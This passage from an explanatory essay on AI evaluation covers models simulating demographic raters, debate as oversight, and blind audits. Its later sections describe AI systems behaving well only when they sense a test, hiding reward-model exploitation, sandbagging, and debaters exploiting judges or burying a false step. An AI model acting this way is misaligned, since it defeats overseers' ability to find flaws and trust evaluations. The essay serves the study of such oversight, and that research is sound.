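Rastogi and colleagues tried this on the 1,000 images in DIVE. They gave a small version of Google's Gemma model the same instructions as their human raters, then measured how similarly the model and each group of people ranked the images. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.02 when the prompt included nothing about the rater, and 0.23 when it included the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Ignoring ties, this means the model and the people put a pair of images in the same order about 51% of the time without those details and 62% with them.

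The model may not have learned much about the groups, though. Its correlation rose by about the same amount for all of them, to between 0.22 and 0.25, so answering as a person of any kind may have made its ratings more sensible. A stricter test would compare the model's ratings with those of older White men after giving it the wrong profile, such as a young Black woman's, and check whether they matched less well than with the right one.

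A model's safety ratings can track the average person's without the model being able to predict which groups will disagree. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4, now several generations old, with 112 people who had rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating, compared with 0.51 for the median person and 0.72 for the average of three people. But when asked which of two ethnic groups would find a conversation less safe, GPT-4 gave answers that were unrelated to the groups' actual ratings. It also rated as safe 27 conversations that most people called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal or other personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking reply.

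*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict people's answers to questions in 20 collections of surveys and experiments. A model scored 0 if it did no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular, and 100 if its predictions were perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, the leading models predicted a particular group's answers less well than the whole population's. Scores dropped by about 10 points for groups defined by religiosity, 5 for political groups and 1 for men and women. An ideologically mixed panel would therefore be among the hardest for these models to imitate.

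Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to be a helpful chatbot, improved predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. Tuning rewards a model for giving one good answer, which makes it less likely to spread its predictions over several.

### Stereotypes and faint copies

A tuned model told to imitate a group may produce a stereotype. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on predicting how offensive, polite or intimate people found a text. When given no demographic profile, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. Telling the tuned models to answer as a Black rater made their offensiveness scores match Black raters' scores less closely. On a 100-point scale, Black raters scored texts about 5 points above average, but the profile raised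 the models' scores by 8. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet telling the tuned models to answer as women raised the models' scores by 4.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar exaggeration in simulated interviews about the economy. Three tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while their untuned versions shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that AI models often give very similar answers for groups that differ sharply in real life. An organiser can't correct for both errors with one adjustment, and would need ratings from real people to know which error a model was making.

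Giving the model a fuller description doesn't solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested five small models with every combination of the demographic facts recorded in five datasets. Agreement with people usually peaked with one to three facts and fell when the prompt included all of them. For some models and tasks, leaving out the profile worked best.

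### What stronger models can predict

Tuned models usually do better at predicting percentages than at role-playing. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models and people what share of women, men or non-binary people would call an online comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. A single woman's rating is weak evidence of what women in general think, because women disagree with one another. People who estimated a group's share also tended to guess too low.

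Men and non-binary people were still significantly better than most models at predicting which comments their two groups would disagree about. For example, one comment said that men are trash. A Qwen model predicted that 42% of non-binary people would call it toxic, reasoning that they were not the target, but 89% did.

The strongest evidence on current models comes from opinion polls. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate:

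worth in people = V ÷ G,

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error. On 961 older survey questions, the models were worth 6 to 23 people. On 250 questions from polls held after their training, which they could not have memorised, they were worth 7 to 49. If a question splits the public 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people will typically be about 10 percentage points off, and a sample of 49 about 7.

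The models were much more useful when they were given some real survey answers. In a weekly American poll, the best model alone estimated the answers of a demographic or political group as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members. Assuming that the group had answered like everyone else was as accurate as surveying 15 members. When the researchers put the overall result in the prompt, the model's estimate was as accurate as surveying 163. A developer could therefore survey a broad human panel and use a model to estimate how far each group departs from the average.

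That may work less well for chatbot safety. Models' training data includes a lot about how Democrats and Republicans differ on poll questions, but much less about how they would judge a new kind of output. Even in polling, half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. On surveys such as those from Africa and Latin America, it was only as informative as polling 13 to 17 people.

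### Sixteen models with the same blind spots

If Bang and colleagues' sixteen models had made unrelated errors, together they would have been worth 207 people on the older surveys. In fact they were worth 25, barely more than the best one alone. For n equally good models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the worth of one model by

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.8, a second model adds 11%, sixteen models add 23%, and no number of models can add more than 25%.

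The two best models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Similarly, *StereoTales* (2026) found that 23 AI raters disagreed less about the harmfulness of stereotypes than human raters did, but this may just reflect shared errors. Using models from several companies does not remove the problem, because they have learned from largely the same public material.

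### Two AI systems before a human judge

As models surpass their overseers in knowledge, even a careful rater with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and take turns making short arguments, then a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. The reward is zero-sum, so each system learns to find flaws in the other's case.

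Suppose two AI systems debate whether a 20,000-line program is safe to install. One argues that line 8,412 sends the user's password to a stranger, and the other has to explain why it doesn't. The judge could never check the whole program but may be able to check that line. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Irving and his colleagues also worked out what debate could achieve with perfect debaters and a judge who reasons correctly but has limited time. If only one system presents its case, the judge can settle problems whose answers have a short proof, a class called NP. After a debate, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes working out who would win many board games. Real judges make mistakes, so the idea needed testing on people.

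In early tests, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges short arguments for two answers to hard questions about a text the judges could not read in full, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Later experiments used longer debates and let judges see which quotations from the text were genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate a story hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with AI models, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without help.

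In these experiments, the single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The results therefore show that two opposed advisers can be better than one partisan adviser, but not that they are better than a neutral investigator.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The judges assessed COVID-19 claims about ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics, so the same debate can help one side of a mixed panel more than the other.

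*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among judges who had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

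The gain is statistically significant, but debate may have contributed less to it than the result suggests. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some judges would have improved by changing their answers at random. Afterwards, the debate group scored nine points higher than the other group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 judges, so chance could easily produce a gap that large.

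Combining the judges' separate verdicts worked better than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after. Judges who discussed the debate were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after.

### When the wrong side wins

A persuasive but wrong debater is most likely to win when the judge has nothing to check. The judges in Michael and Khan's experiments could at least rely on the quotations. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates without a hidden text, AI judges did not consistently do better than when they answered directly. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

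Debate can make weak judges less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of one small AI judge, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates. Prior beliefs can also make a false argument more convincing. When told to start from a false belief, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find it. In the program example, it could split its argument that the program is safe into 500 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the false step.

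Debaters who train against a judge may also learn that judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and found that accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. More encouragingly, Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that training by debate made a model less likely to cheat to earn its reward than ordinary AI feedback did.

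Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that diverse juries might make judges harder to exploit. Suppose a debater has one trick that fools 80% of conservatives and 30% of liberals, and another that does the reverse. It can choose the trick that suits an all-conservative or all-liberal jury of three and fool a majority 90% of the time. Against a mixed jury of two conservatives and one liberal, its better trick still fools a majority 74% of the time.

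Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read debates and then discuss them, and found some support for diverse juries. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the judges were different models playing different kinds of people, these rates were 11% and 28%. Discussion raised the diverse panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not help the uniform panels.

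The researchers changed both the models and the personas, so the benefit could have come from either. They also told the judges which beliefs to start with, which guaranteed a disagreement. Without these instructions, the models might all start with the same mistake, as Bang and colleagues' models usually did, leaving no disagreement for a discussion to resolve.

### Good behaviour during a test

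A panel that rates answers or judges debates sees only what a model writes. If a model behaves well because its prompts look like a test, its answers contain no failure for the panel to find. Suppose ten models are safe, another ten would misbehave in real use, and all twenty give the same answers during testing. A panel that flags 30% of the safe models will on average also flag 30% of those that would misbehave. The panel cannot tell the two groups apart (its d′ is zero), whatever its members' backgrounds, beliefs or interests.

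The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, and that recent models often consider whether they are being tested. A mixed group of testers might help a little, because people who ask about their own lives write prompts that look more like ordinary use. But overseers will probably learn more from evidence that is harder for a model to tailor to a test. They can read records of real use, search the training data for examples that reward bad behaviour, or examine the model's internal activity. These tasks depend heavily on access and technical skill.

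### Blind audits with a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well people find hidden failures by deliberately training one into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

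Three teams discovered the hidden aim. Between them, they searched the training data, questioned the model and examined its internal activity. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its replies. This is only one failure, but it suggests that a panel restricted to outputs may miss a flaw that people with more access can find.

An audit should also include normal models, so that false alarms count against a team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, mixed normal models with models trained to hide their abilities under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Retraining a model on a single correct example brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved normal models, which led to false alarms.

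These audits did not compare teams with different politics or interests. But researchers know which models they have altered, so they could compare uniform, diverse and adversarial panels by counting the planted flaws each panel found and the normal models it wrongly flagged.

Such a comparison would need many more than four teams. When three out of four succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Researchers would need about 58 panels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75% and 50%. Having each panel examine several models would reduce that number, although results from the same panel are not fully independent.

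The choice of flaws would also matter, because political or religious diversity would do little to help a panel find a tendency to favour chocolate. A better test might use a model that gives worse financial advice to people who mention going to church. Researchers could ask people from opposed camps to design flaws for each other's panels to find, so that the test isn't limited to flaws the researchers would think of themselves.
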